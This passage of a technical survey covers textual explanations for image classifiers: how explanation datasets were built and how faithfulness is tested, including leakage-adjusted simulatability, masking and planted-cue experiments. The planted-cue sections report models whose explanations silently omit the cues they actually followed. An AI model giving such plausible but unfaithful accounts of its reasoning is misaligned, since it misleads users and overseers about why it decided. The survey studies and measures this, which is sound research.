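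The explanation part computes a second map. It turns the predicted activity into a vector $a$ and multiplies it, number by number, with a vector for each cell that comes from the answering part. Two small layers convert the result into a score for the cell, and a softmax converts the scores into weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1. These weights are the "pointing" that the user sees. Because $a$ affects every score, the same picture can produce a different map under a different label. The model then adds up the cells again with the new weights and combines the result with the label once more,

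$$h = \Big(W\sum_i \alpha_i v_i + b\Big)\odot a,$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned and $\odot$ means multiplication number by number. An LSTM writes the sentence from $h$. When there is a question, its vector joins the product too.

PJ-X learns where to point only by learning which image cells help it predict the annotators' words, and it never trains on marked regions. An annotator who mentions a "mountain path" for an image labeled "mountain biking" indirectly teaches the model to give weight to the path.

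### Explanations compared with descriptions

The images in ACT-X also had ordinary descriptions from an earlier project, so Park and colleagues could train the same model on either the descriptions or the explanations. In both cases they compared the model's output with human explanations.

| Model on ACT-X | Training sentences | Attention for explaining | BLEU-4, given the true label | BLEU-4, given the predicted label | At least as good as the human explanation |
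|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of Hendricks and colleagues | descriptions | no | 12.9 | not reported | 17.4% |
| PJ-X | descriptions | yes | 6.9 | 5.2 | 22.9% |
| PJ-X without attention | explanations | no | 16.9 | 11.9 | 21.4% |
| PJ-X | explanations | yes | 24.5 | 15.3 | 38.2% |

BLEU-4 is a version of BLEU that counts shared phrases of up to four words. The last column gives the share of images for which at least two of three judges found the generated sentence equal to or better than the human one. The judges didn't know which sentence was which, and they saw 1,000 test images on which the model had predicted the right activity.

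Park and colleagues conclude that explanation systems need data collected for the purpose. The gap of 24.5 to 6.9 somewhat overstates the case, because the reference sentences all complete the same opening. A model trained on thousands of such completions will share phrases with them, while one trained on descriptions won't, even if it gives a good reason. The judges' verdict is a fairer comparison, with a gap of 38.2% to 22.9%. Better data alone were also not enough. The model trained on explanations without attention did slightly worse with the judges than the model trained on descriptions with attention, though on VQA-X it did better, at 40.1% against 34.5%.

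BLEU-4 falls from 24.5 to 15.3 when PJ-X explains its own prediction instead of the true activity. When a prediction is wrong, the model justifies the wrong activity. In one case it predicted "vacuuming", pointed to an object that looked like a vacuum cleaner and wrote a sentence to match. Park and colleagues rightly see this as a sign that the answer and the explanation are consistent, but any generator that receives the label as input and learns to justify labels would behave this way.

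### Did the sentence give away the prediction?

Park and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people spot the model's mistakes. Participants saw the image, the correct answer and an explanation, but not the model's prediction, and guessed whether the prediction was right. The prediction was right half the time. On ACT-X, people guessed correctly 51.5% of the time without an explanation and 80.5% of the time with PJ-X's sentence and highlighted region. On VQA-X, the figure rose from 57.5% to 70.0%.

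The explanations may have revealed only the hidden prediction, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that they reveal anything else about the model. Suppose the correct activity is mopping and the model predicted vacuuming. The generator writes that the man is pushing a vacuum cleaner over a carpet. The participant compares this with "mopping" and concludes that the model was wrong, without learning why. Showing the word "vacuuming" would have worked better, since anyone who sees both the prediction and the correct answer can get nearly every case right. The rule against naming the activity in the training sentences does little to hide it, as "riding a bicycle down a mountain path" shows.

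The other results support this reading. With PJ-X trained on descriptions, which don't offer reasons, people still reached 72.5%, accounting for 21 of the 29 points gained. The remaining eight may come from better evidence or from sentences more closely tied to the activity, which would reveal the activity more reliably. The test can't separate the two because it has no condition in which people see the prediction without an explanation. It also reverses the usual situation, in which a user knows the prediction and wants to know the correct answer.

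### Sentences converted from other sources

Asking people to justify hundreds of thousands of labels is expensive, so some researchers have converted existing text instead. *e-ViL* introduced the largest early dataset made this way, e-SNLI-VE, which has over 430,000 examples. The task is to decide whether a sentence is true of a photograph, false of it, or neither ("neutral"). The labels and explanations came from an older dataset, where they described how the sentence related to a caption of the photograph rather than to the photograph itself.

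Replacing captions with images caused errors, because a photograph shows more than one caption mentions. One caption described a man and a woman getting married, and the sentence to be judged said they were inside a church. The caption neither confirms nor rules this out, so "neutral" was the right label for the text. But another caption of the same photograph mentions an open-air wedding, so the right label for the image is "false". In a hand-checked sample, 38.6% of the neutral labels were wrong. After the merger, only 42% of the explanations were both correct and relevant, and 36% were of low quality.

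The researchers then removed explanations containing words such as "synonym" or "rephrasing", because these were about the caption's wording. They also removed pairs in which the caption and the sentence were nearly identical. For the neutral examples in the validation and test sets, workers chose new labels and wrote new explanations. In a final check, annotators found that 82.8% of the explanations justified the answer at least weakly, compared with 91.4% for VQA-X. Traces of the dataset's textual origin remain. In *Uni-NLX*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2023) trained a model partly on this dataset, and it justified "Some people down near a creek" with "children are people", which follows from the meaning of the words and can be known without the photograph.

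Hospital reports are a more promising source, because radiologists often give reasons for a diagnosis. Kayser, Emde and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language*, extracted such sentences from 227,827 chest X-ray reports to build MIMIC-NLE. They looked for phrases such as "compatible with" and "worrisome for", and used a program that detects 14 findings in clinical text. With a radiologist's help, they wrote 12 rules to determine which finding in a sentence was the diagnosis and which was the evidence. For example, if a sentence mentions both consolidation (lung tissue filled with something other than air) and pneumonia, the consolidation is the evidence. Some combinations of findings were too ambiguous to use. MIMIC-NLE contains 38,003 pairs of images and explanations.

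One of the researchers checked 100 of these and found that 92% correctly used the extracted evidence to explain the extracted diagnosis. But a clinician who looked at 50 scans gave the radiologists' own sentences an average of only 3.2 out of 5, slightly above the 2.6 to 2.9 for sentences from three trained generators. Kayser and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to disagreement between the clinician and the radiologists, who sometimes knew more about the patient. Some sentences also refer to a change since an earlier scan. A generator that trains on them can learn to report changes that can't be seen in a single image.

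Other sentences contain little evidence to learn from. *WeNLEX* quotes one from the dataset, "Findings most consistent with moderate pulmonary edema", which gives a diagnosis but no reason. About 15% of the sentences have no detectable evidence, and about 77% cite lung opacity, a general term for a white area. Still, the radiologists who wrote these sentences had reached the diagnosis themselves, so their reasons are probably closer to an actual decision, though not a classifier's, than those of an annotator who started from the answer.

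### Reasons written without seeing the image

Sammani and Deligiannis built the ImageNetX dataset by using ChatGPT to write explanations for ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They gave it each category name and asked for the object's "physical features and characteristics" in at most 50 words, repeating the prompt 50 times per category to get 50,000 texts. They set aside 3,000 texts for validation and testing and attached each of the other 47,000 to three training photographs of its category, for about 141,000 training examples.

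The language model wrote the training texts without seeing any photographs. In the terms of Hendricks and colleagues, these texts are definitions, and pairing them with images didn't make them explanations. A text that mentions a white head may be paired with a photograph of a young bald eagle, whose head is still brown. The texts also mention features that no photograph can show. After training on them, a model explained the label "bald eagle" by the white head and hooked yellow beak, but also by keen eyesight and a weight of up to 14 pounds, which an image classifier can't have used.

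Sammani and Deligiannis checked that the 50 texts for a category differ from one another. They also showed that adding explanations from a model trained on the dataset to the category names raises CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 64.9% to 66.6%. This suggests that the texts describe the categories, but neither check compares a text with its photograph. In a footnote, they caution that "explanations" here means additional information about the predicted label, not an account of the model's decision process. That description is accurate given how they made the data, but in the main text they still call a bird's red breast and greyish-brown back concepts that "influenced the prediction".

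The researchers used ChatGPT to create a second dataset, VQA-ParaX, by turning long image descriptions into questions, answers and explanations. When they asked it to explain an answer, it mostly wrote that the text mentioned the answer. This was true, since ChatGPT had only the text to go on, but useless for training an image model. They then asked instead for "more information about the answer" and included an example to imitate, in which the sport is baseball and the players are on a baseball diamond with a ball and a bat. They were thus asking for plausible reasons instead of the accurate one.

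*Multi-Rationale Explainable Object Recognition via Contrastive Conditional Inference* (2025) partly addresses the problem of explanations that mention features not visible in the image. In ImageNet and the five other datasets it uses, each category has about seven reasons, but each image is labeled with only one. An object detector searches each image for all of its category's reasons and keeps those it finds with confidence above 0.1, while people check for mistakes. This raises the average to three reasons per image. The threshold is low, but it at least requires some evidence of each added reason in the image.

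### Newer medical collections

Much of the data from 2025 and 2026 is for medical images and consists of chains of thought, which set out reasoning step by step before giving an answer. Language models write much of it because specialists' time is expensive. For *CheXPO* (2025), GPT-4o added reasons to existing questions and answers about chest X-rays. It was instructed to rely only on visual evidence and never refer to reports or earlier diagnoses. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) reports using a model to write 100,000 new explanations for e-SNLI-VE from the correct labels, because the human-written ones were not detailed enough.

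MedChain, the dataset in *Think Before You Locate* (Dukre, Kolli and colleagues, 2026), has 182,573 examples in which the task is to find a region in a series of scans. A large model was given the scans, the question and the correct region, and wrote an explanation of why that region was the answer. It was told to include one or two brief self-checks and not to mention that it already had the answer, so the text reads like a search that never took place. Dukre and colleagues are unusually open about this, stating that each text explains the annotated answer and is not a faithful record of how any model found it. A medical expert reviewed 2,000 of the explanations and accepted 98.25%, which is good evidence that they are plausible.

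Automatic checks can be harsher. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), which covers persuasive images rather than medical ones, tested whether the image supported each model-written explanation and whether the explanation matched the decision. It flagged 27,481 explanations (22.6%) for failing at least one test. The two studies used different material and standards, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but what "verified" means for a synthetic dataset depends on what was checked.

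Other teams drew on experts. *Skin-R1* (2025) takes images, reasons and diagnoses from a dermatology textbook. In *Step-CoT*, Fan, Ou and colleagues (2026) organised more than 10,000 clinical cases into expert-curated steps that follow a diagnostic workflow. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) combines expert reasoning with generated text. The researchers recorded radiologists' reasoning, then had language models rewrite about 100,000 ordinary reports in the same tone. The findings in the rewritten reports come from the originals, but the language models added the deliberation.

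The most ambitious expert collection is *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026), for which 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries interpreted 50,312 chest X-rays. They explained their reasoning aloud while using a cursor to trace the areas they were considering, and corrected the transcripts themselves. The median reading took 5.3 minutes. In a blind comparison on 300 X-rays, three other radiologists rated the human reasoning 4.81 out of 5 and the reasoning of three AI models, including GPT 5.2, between 3.89 and 4.14.

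Sharma and colleagues then trained copies of one vision-language model on different texts for the same images. Average accuracy on two outside test sets was 52.3% after training on human reasoning, 50.5% after training on ordinary reports and 25.0% after training on reasoning written by GPT 5.2. The original model scored 40.3%, but only because it labelled almost every X-ray normal. *S-Chain* (2025) reports a much smaller advantage of 4 to 5 points for expert-annotated reasoning over text from GPT-4.1. Expert data gave better results in both studies, though the size of the benefit evidently depends on the dataset and the quality of the synthetic text.

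### What these sentences are good for

Human explanations teach a generator to write a short, grammatical reason instead of a list of features, and to use the vocabulary of the field. A radiologist expects the word "consolidation", which a system can't produce by analysing a classifier's neurons unless it also has some source of medical language. A modest number of explanations may be enough to teach form and vocabulary. *WeNLEX*, which takes its main training signal from the classifier, needs as few as five clinician-written examples per diagnosis.

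Explanation data can also affect the classifier. Kayser and colleagues used the training signal from the sentences to adjust the image network, so that its features would have to encode the evidence radiologists mention. Classification improved with only one of their three generators. The area under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance, rose from 65.2 to 66.4 with that generator and fell to 64.6 and 62.5 with the other two.

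Reference sentences also let researchers measure the quality of explanations and compare systems easily. The measurements are rough, because one label can have many good explanations. As *e-ViL* points out, a girl may be happy "because she has a big smile on her face" or because her team has just scored. Even experts describe the same X-ray very differently. In CheXthought, the average similarity between two readers' accounts was only 0.35, where identical texts score 1. Kayser and colleagues designed a score for whether a generated sentence cites the same evidence as the radiologist's. The generator that scored highest, at 78.0%, got the worst rating from the clinician. It had learned to mention lung opacity, which is usually the listed evidence.

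### Whose reasons the generator learns

The deeper problem is that the generator learns to imitate the annotators, even if every sentence they write is accurate and well written. Each training example consists of an image $x$, its correct label $c^*$ and an annotator's sentence $e$. The loss, like the relevance loss of the 2016 generator, is high when the generator gives that sentence a low probability $q(e\mid x,c^*)$. The average loss is lowest when $q(e\mid x,c^*)$ equals $p_{\text{ann}}(e\mid x,c^*)$, the probability that an annotator would write $e$ for that image and label. The classifier may supply the features that represent $x$, but it has no influence on which sentence counts as correct.

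Giving the generator more information about the classifier doesn't solve this. Take the husky classifier that relies on snow, and suppose the generator receives an extra input that identifies snow as the deciding feature. But the annotators, who know the dog is a husky, have written about pointed ears and a thick coat. Each time the generator uses the new input to write "snow", its loss goes up, so training teaches it to ignore the input. It would learn to report the classifier's reasons only where they match the annotators'.

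PJ-X provides some evidence of this effect. Park and colleagues asked people to mark the regions that best justified each answer, then compared the marks with the model's two attention maps. On ACT-X, the map PJ-X used to predict the activity had a rank correlation of only 0.01 with the human marks, while the map it used to explain the activity reached 0.39. The explanation map was therefore better at pointing where people would, which Park and colleagues present as an improvement. But the model had learned to point at the annotators' evidence, and its prediction had used a different map. *Attentive Explanations* acknowledges that the prediction map may be more useful for understanding and debugging a model. Attention maps are an imperfect guide to what drives a prediction, so the mismatch suggests but does not prove that the explanation points to different evidence from what the model used.

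Sharma and colleagues found something similar when they added the radiologists' cursor traces to the training data. Accuracy rose from 52.3% to 62.7%, but the correlation between the model's heatmaps and the areas the radiologists had traced fell from 0.083 to $-0.004$. As far as heatmaps can measure this, the model improved without coming to rely on the same parts of the image as the radiologists.

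The problem is most serious when the classifier is wrong. In use, the system replaces $c^*$ with the predicted label $\hat{c}$. If the two differ, the generator has to justify a label that no annotator justified for that image, so it relies on what people wrote about other images where that label was correct. This is why PJ-X explains "vacuuming" by referring to something that looks like a vacuum cleaner. MIMIC-NLE also leaves out sentences that only rule out a disease, so when a classifier misses a case of pneumonia, the generator has no examples that teach it to explain the negative prediction.

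Common evaluation methods hide the gap. Park and colleagues' judges rated explanations only for correct predictions, and Kayser and colleagues also scored only those. *e-ViL* assumes, as a simplification, that an explanation of a wrong answer is always false, so a sentence that correctly attributed a mistaken "husky" prediction to the snow would score zero.

Collecting the missing data would be difficult. *WeNLEX* points out that it would require reference explanations for every combination of right and wrong predictions, and that these combinations differ between classifiers. Annotators also couldn't write the explanations just by looking at the images. A person who sees a German shepherd labelled "husky" can suggest why someone might confuse the two, but can't tell whether this classifier relied on the ears or the snow.

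## How can one test whether an explanation matches what the classifier relied on?

Researchers have no list of a classifier's true reasons to check an explanation against, so they use several tests instead. Some compare the explanation with sentences written by people or with the image, without measuring the classifier. Others change the image, the network or the training data and measure the effect on the prediction or the explanation.

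### Overlap with human sentences

The easiest test uses BLEU, CIDEr or a similar score to compare the generated sentence with sentences that people wrote for the same image. METEOR also accepts synonyms and different endings of a word as matches, and BERTScore compares words using a language model's vectors for them, so "dog" and "puppy" count as close. A good score shows that the sentence resembles what annotators wrote.

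*e-ViL* measured how well such scores track human ratings. For each combination of four explanation systems and three datasets, it used 300 images for which the system had answered correctly. Three workers rated each explanation after answering the question themselves, and the researchers discarded the rating if the worker's answer was wrong. Workers judged whether the explanation justified the answer by choosing "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" or "no", worth 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. They also rated a human explanation for every image, without knowing which was which. The table gives the rank correlation between automatic scores and human ratings for 3,566 generated explanations. A correlation of 1 means the scores and ratings rank the explanations in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

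| Score | All datasets | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 |
| CIDEr | 0.245 | 0.404 | 0.133 | 0.093 |
| METEOR | 0.288 | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 |
| BERTScore | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 |

Even the best score correlates only weakly with the ratings. The correlations are lowest on VCR, a set of commonsense questions about film stills, where those for BLEU and CIDEr are not statistically significant.

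A better automatic score still wouldn't measure faithfulness, because the ratings reflect only plausibility. One of the four systems, RVT, used little information from the image, yet its explanations got an average rating of 62.8 out of 100, against 59.2 for PJ-X. *e-ViL* attributes this to RVT's language model, which had learned to write convincing explanations without relying much on the image. The paper leaves faithfulness to future work.

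This test accepts an unfaithful explanation if it sounds like an annotator wrote it, and it can reject a faithful one. *UNBOX* (2026), which describes in words what a classifier responds to, gives the example of a classifier that associates the label "space bar" with typing at a keyboard. "Typing at a keyboard" would be an accurate explanation, but it shares few words with an annotator's description of a long key. The test is also biased when the classifier is wrong. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that a sentence supporting the correct label then gets a higher BLEU score than one supporting the model's actual prediction.

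### Similarity to the picture

CLIPScore is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the explanation, so it doesn't require human-written sentences for comparison. A good score shows that the text fits the picture. But as with the brambling's seeds, an explanation can score well by naming any visible feature, whether or not that feature affected the label.

The ranking of methods also depends on which images researchers score the explanations against. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* presents TEXTER, which synthesises "concept images" of what the most influential neurons respond to and picks the phrases closest to them. An older method, Text-To-Concept, picks the phrases closest to the features of the photograph as a whole. For one classifier, each method did better on the kind of image it uses to choose phrases. Text-To-Concept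 scored higher against the original photographs (0.317 to 0.311), and TEXTER scored higher against the concept images (0.238 to 0.231).

Phrases drawn at random from the same concept bank scored 0.308 and 0.231, barely lower than the chosen ones. All the phrases in the bank were written for the predicted label, and every scored text also included the class name, which probably narrows the differences further.

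### Predicting the classifier's output

Simulatability measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output. Hase and colleagues developed a version for language models, in which the observer can be a person or another model. Let $x_i$ be an input, $\hat{y}_i$ the model's output and $\hat{e}_i$ its explanation. Write $\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, \hat{e}_i]$ for a number that is 1 if the observer guesses $\hat{y}_i$ correctly from the input and the explanation, and 0 otherwise. The accuracy gained from the explanations is

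$$\text{Gain} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, \hat{e}_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i]\Big).$$

The subtraction removes credit for outputs that the observer could guess from the input alone, but not for label leakage, which occurs when the explanation gives away the output. For example, "This is a husky because it looks like a husky" would produce a large gain even though it explains nothing.

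To correct for leakage, the observer also guesses from the explanation without the input. If that guess is right, the explanation counts as leaking and $k_i = 1$; otherwise $k_i = 0$. Hase and colleagues compute the gain separately for the $n_1$ leaking and $n_0$ non-leaking explanations, then average the two results to get the leakage-adjusted simulatability, or LAS:

$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i = k}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, \hat{e}_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i]\Big), \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1\right).$$

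They don't regard leakage as a fault in itself, since good explanations often leak. They estimate that human explanations gave away the answer about 85% of the time on a set of commonsense questions and 97% of the time on a task about pairs of sentences. Averaging the leaking and non-leaking groups equally keeps the leaking majority from dominating the score. But when 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% determine half the score, which makes the score noisy.

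Before the correction, one system's explanations let the observer, a language model called T5, predict 99.97% of outputs on the sentence pairs, compared with 98.36% for human explanations. After the correction, the two scored almost the same, at 4.34 and 4.31 points. Another system went from 93.72% to a LAS of $-15.83$, because the explanations that didn't reveal the answer misled the observer. Crowd workers' ratings didn't follow LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer.

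*NLX-GPT* (Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis, 2022) treats it as a merit when an explanation reveals the answer. Its "explain-predict" test gives a language model the question and the explanation but not the image, and measures how often the model recovers the answer. For example, the model recovers "giraffe" from "it has a long neck and black spots". The success rate on VQA-X was 77.8% for generated explanations and 86.4% for human ones. The test measures what Hase and colleagues call leakage.

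LAS is still an imperfect test of faithfulness, because the observer predicts the output for the same input that the explanation describes. Any sentence that fits the label can help with that. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead show the observer the model's answer to one question and have it predict the answer to a slightly different one, with and without the explanation. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

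$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

If the observer's accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, for example, the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is 0.09/0.30, or 0.3. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models on short descriptions of patients, employees and the like, and paired each description with a real one that differed in at most two features. The NSG ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations carried information about the models' behaviour. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five observer models to the wrong prediction.

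A false explanation is much less likely to pass this version of the test. If an observer is told that the classifier labeled a dog "husky" because of its ears, they would predict "husky" for the same dog on grass, but the classifier, which relies on snow, would output "German shepherd". The test works only if husky ears and snow sometimes appear separately in the related images. If every husky in the collection stands on snow, an observer given the false reason would predict the label as well as one given the true reason. Finding suitable pairs is also harder with photographs than with patient records, which have a fixed list of features to change.

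### Covering the region the text names

A masking test hides the evidence an explanation mentions and measures how much the prediction changes. Wojciechowski and colleagues had annotators read an explanation and cover the parts of the image it mentioned with white rectangles, up to half the picture. The classifier's label changed for 88% of images with their method's explanations, 60% with those of NLX-GPT and 50% with ordinary captions. In the opposite experiment, annotators kept the mentioned parts and covered everything else. If the explanation mentions enough evidence, the label should stay the same. It changed for 66% of images with their method, 84% with NLX-GPT and 80% with captions.

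The ranking of the methods is encouraging, but the test is easy to pass. Captions don't depend on the classifier's decision, yet covering what they mention still changed half the labels. White rectangles create pictures unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier's accuracy was only 41.4%, so its predictions may have been easy to change. Longer explanations also have an advantage. The one for a "lakeside" picture mentions water in the lower half, mountains in the upper half and walkways in a corner, which lets the annotator cover almost anything. A fairer comparison would also cover an equally large area elsewhere in the image and count only the additional effect.

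Researchers can automate the test with CLIPSeg, a network that finds the image region matching a phrase. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* uses CLIPSeg to gradually delete the best-matching areas, or add them to a blank image, while tracking the probability of the predicted class. In the deletion test, where a lower average probability is better, one classifier scored 0.280 with TEXTER's phrases, 0.300 with random phrases from the concept bank and 0.308 with Text-To-Concept's. Text-To-Concept, which chooses phrases by their similarity to the picture, therefore did slightly worse than random selection.

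Yamauchi and colleagues object that some cues can't be separated by masking. Hiding the "snake body" also hides the "scaly texture", so an explanation that wrongly names one scores as well as an explanation that correctly names the other. Relational cues, such as two birds feeding together, are hard to mask at all, as are absent features.

A faithful explanation can also fail a test that covers the feature it cites and checks whether the label changes. Suppose a classifier outputs "western grebe" if it detects either the red eye or the water. In a photo that shows both, covering the eye leaves the label unchanged, even though the eye was part of the reason.

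### Switching off the neurons the text points to

Researchers can also test an explanation by masking neurons inside the network rather than part of the image. Wojciechowski and colleagues gave annotators an explanation and a list of neurons, each with a short description of the pattern it detects. The annotators chose up to five neurons that they thought had most influenced the prediction, and the researchers ran the classifier again with those neurons masked. A large drop in the predicted class's probability shows that the explanation led annotators to neurons that mattered. The drop was about five times as large when annotators used explanations from the researchers' own method as when they used the alternatives.

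This approach avoids patched-up pictures and cues that share a region, but it depends on the neuron descriptions. Wojciechowski and colleagues built their explanations from the same kind of descriptions that appeared on the annotators' list. The comparison favours explanations that share the list's vocabulary, because an annotator can easily match "gushes of water" when it appears in both places but has to interpret a caption that mentions "a stream".

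The neuron descriptions may also be incomplete. If a neuron labelled "pointed ears" also responds to snow, switching it off may lower the husky score because of the snow, which seems to confirm a false explanation about ears. An explanation that uses a general word can also pass the test by luck. Anyone explaining "sea" would choose the neuron labelled "water", even without any information from the classifier.

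### One stock sentence for similar images

The "retrieval-based attack" of Sammani and colleagues looks for generators that give similar images one stock explanation, as when every surfer "is riding a wave". Starting from one image, it uses CLIP to find $K$ similar ones, generates an explanation for each, and turns each explanation into a vector $v_k$ of length 1 with a language model. The score is the average similarity over all pairs, with negative values set to zero:

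$$s = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\max\left(0,\; v_i \cdot v_j\right).$$

This measure is a similarity, although the paper calls it a distance, and lower scores are better. For questions about images, a second version keeps the question fixed and varies the picture. NLX-GPT's explanations of activities in ACT-X scored 63.8 out of 100 with 5 retrieved images and 48.2 with 15. The drop probably has little to do with the generator. The fifteenth match is usually less like the original than the fifth, so the score depends on how many similar images the collection contains.

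A low score shows that the sentences vary from picture to picture, but not that they vary for the right reason. A captioning model that mentions a different visible detail each time would pass easily. But if the husky classifier relied on snow in all five pictures, the faithful explanation would be the same each time and would get the worst possible score.

### The same picture with another classifier

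A faithful method must be able to give different explanations for two classifiers that reach the same label for different reasons. To test this, researchers keep the photograph and label fixed, swap the classifier, and compare the explanations. The 2016 generator would fail this test if the two classifiers differed only in their heads.

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* reports an encouraging result. For a picture labelled "goldfish", its method, TEXTER, explained the predictions of two convolutional networks by features such as "bright orange coloration" and that of a transformer, a different type of network, by cues such as "glass aquarium". A method that only described the picture would not be expected to give different explanations for different networks.

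But the change could also be noise, because a generator that draws its words at random gives different sentences even for the same classifier. The comparison therefore needs repeated runs with the classifier unchanged. A difference also doesn't show that either sentence is right. For the goldfish, a test would have to remove the aquarium and check whether the transformer's score falls further than the other two networks' scores. If two classifiers rely on the same cue, a faithful explanation should stay the same.

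In a related comparison for language models, Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanations with those of another model that had given the same answers. The original model's explanations helped observers more, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that they contained information specific to the original model, beyond what could be inferred from its answers.

### Planting a cue

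All these tests involve inferring an unknown reason for the prediction. Researchers can instead create a known reason by planting a spurious cue and confirming that it changes the prediction. They then check whether the explanation names the cue.

Planting a cue in training data is simple. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), which covers non-textual explanations, adds a red square to photographs of one bird species and a green square to those of another. A classifier trained on these pictures can learn the colour of the square instead of the shape of the beak. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025), also on non-textual explanations, adds a bright pixel to the corner of every test image of one class as a distractor. Such a pixel could serve as a control, since a faithful explanation should omit it if the classifier never learned to use it.

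Recent studies have mostly tested textual explanations by planting cues in the input of vision-language models. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) used 100 questions about which of two boxed objects was closer to the camera. Each question appeared twice, once with a cue favouring the right answer and once with a cue favouring the wrong one. When the model's answer followed the cue, another model, GPT-4.1, checked whether the explanation gave the cue as a reason.

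Explanations named written hints more often than visual cues, and hardly ever named subtle visual cues, such as a thicker box or whether an object was on the left or right. Only models trained to reason with reinforcement learning named cues at more than a negligible rate. Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested cues that the models had picked up on their own. When models classified birds as water or land birds, their explanations often gave the background as a reason. When they classified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, no model's explanation gave gender as a reason, though many explanations mentioned it. The researchers suspect that models name a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. If so, explanations are most likely to omit the cues that users would most want to know about.

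Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, show why the score should record both how often the model follows a cue and how often the explanation names it. They count silent failures, in which the model chooses the wrong answer that the cue supports without mentioning the cue:

$$\text{silent failures} = \text{cue-following errors} \times \left(1 - \text{share of those errors that name the cue}\right).$$

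On 50 pictures of coloured polygons, the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed misleading marks in the image 44 times, and in 40 of those cases its explanation didn't mention them. When the researchers added a misleading written hint, the model made 49 errors. Its explanations mentioned only the hint in 35 of these, the marks in 8, and neither cue in 6. Counting any mention of a cue as a success would have made the explanations seem more open, even though they still rarely mentioned the marks. Newer models show the same failure. In a smaller run, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna followed the planted cues on 19 of 22 questions about artistic style and visual similarity, and its explanations never named them.

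An unfaithful explanation can pass the test if the planted cue is conspicuous. A captioning model with no connection to the classifier would mention a large red square because it is odd. To catch this, one can show the same square to a classifier that ignores it and check that the explanation leaves it out. Passing is also weak evidence that explanations will reveal cues nobody planted. The closest match to the husky classifier would be a cue planted through training, which Balasubramanian and colleagues acknowledge they did not use.

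### A false sentence in three tests

An invented example shows how much the choice of test matters. It pairs the husky classifier that relies on snow with a generator that almost always mentions pointed ears and a thick grey coat.

For the simulatability test, an observer guesses the classifier's labels for 100 photographs of similar-looking dogs. The explanation alone reveals the label for 80 of them. For these, the observer guesses 56 labels correctly without the explanation and 76 with it, a gain of 20/80, or 0.25. For the other 20, correct guesses rise from 14 to 15, a gain of 0.05. The leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score is the average of the two gains, $(0.25 + 0.05)/2 = 0.15$. The explanations pass even after the correction for leakage because they fit the label and most huskies in the collection stand on snow anyway.

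For the masking test, an annotator covers the ears and coat in one photograph with grey rectangles. The probability of "husky" falls from 0.92 to 0.38, and the sentence passes again. But the rectangle over the coat also hides most of the snow around the dog. If the annotator traced the dog's outline instead, the probability would fall only to 0.89.

The planted-cue test uses 100 German shepherds, each shown once on grass and once on snow. The classifier labels 88 of them "German shepherd" on grass but "husky" on snow, which confirms that it relies on the background. The generator mentions snow, the true reason, in only 2 of those 88 cases (about 2%). It clearly fails this test, although a LAS of 0.15 and a probability drop of 0.54 would have looked good in a table of results.

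### Which tests have a known right answer?

Only the planted-cue test has a known right answer, and that answer covers only the planted cue. Swapping the classifier nearly provides one if the researchers trained the two classifiers to use different cues. With ordinary classifiers, they know only that the explanations should be able to differ between the two.

The other tests are proxies. Simulatability, masking and switching off neurons at least depend on how the classifier behaves, so a bad result is informative if the intervention was clean. Overlap with human sentences, CLIPScore and the retrieval test don't measure the classifier's behaviour, so a completely false explanation can score well on any of them. Balasubramanian and colleagues chose to test for known cues because this requires the fewest assumptions. In their view, simulatability assumes that a model behaves consistently across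 related questions, and comparing explanations with heatmaps assumes that the heatmaps are faithful.

A known right answer also makes it possible to test the tests. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits language models to create pairs of explanations in which one, $u$, is known to be more faithful than the other, $v$. The diagnosticity of a test $F$ is the share of such pairs in which it gives the faithful explanation the higher score:

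$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v)\in Z}\mathbb{1}\left[F(u) > F(v)\right],$$

where $Z$ is the set of pairs. A test that gave random scores would reach about 0.5.

Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for different measurements. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses two of them. One combines several signals into a continuous score, and the other is a yes-or-no test of whether a small edit to the input changes the model's output as expected. In a thesis that includes an evaluation of faithfulness tests for step-by-step reasoning, Sun argues that no single measure is sufficient for all tasks.

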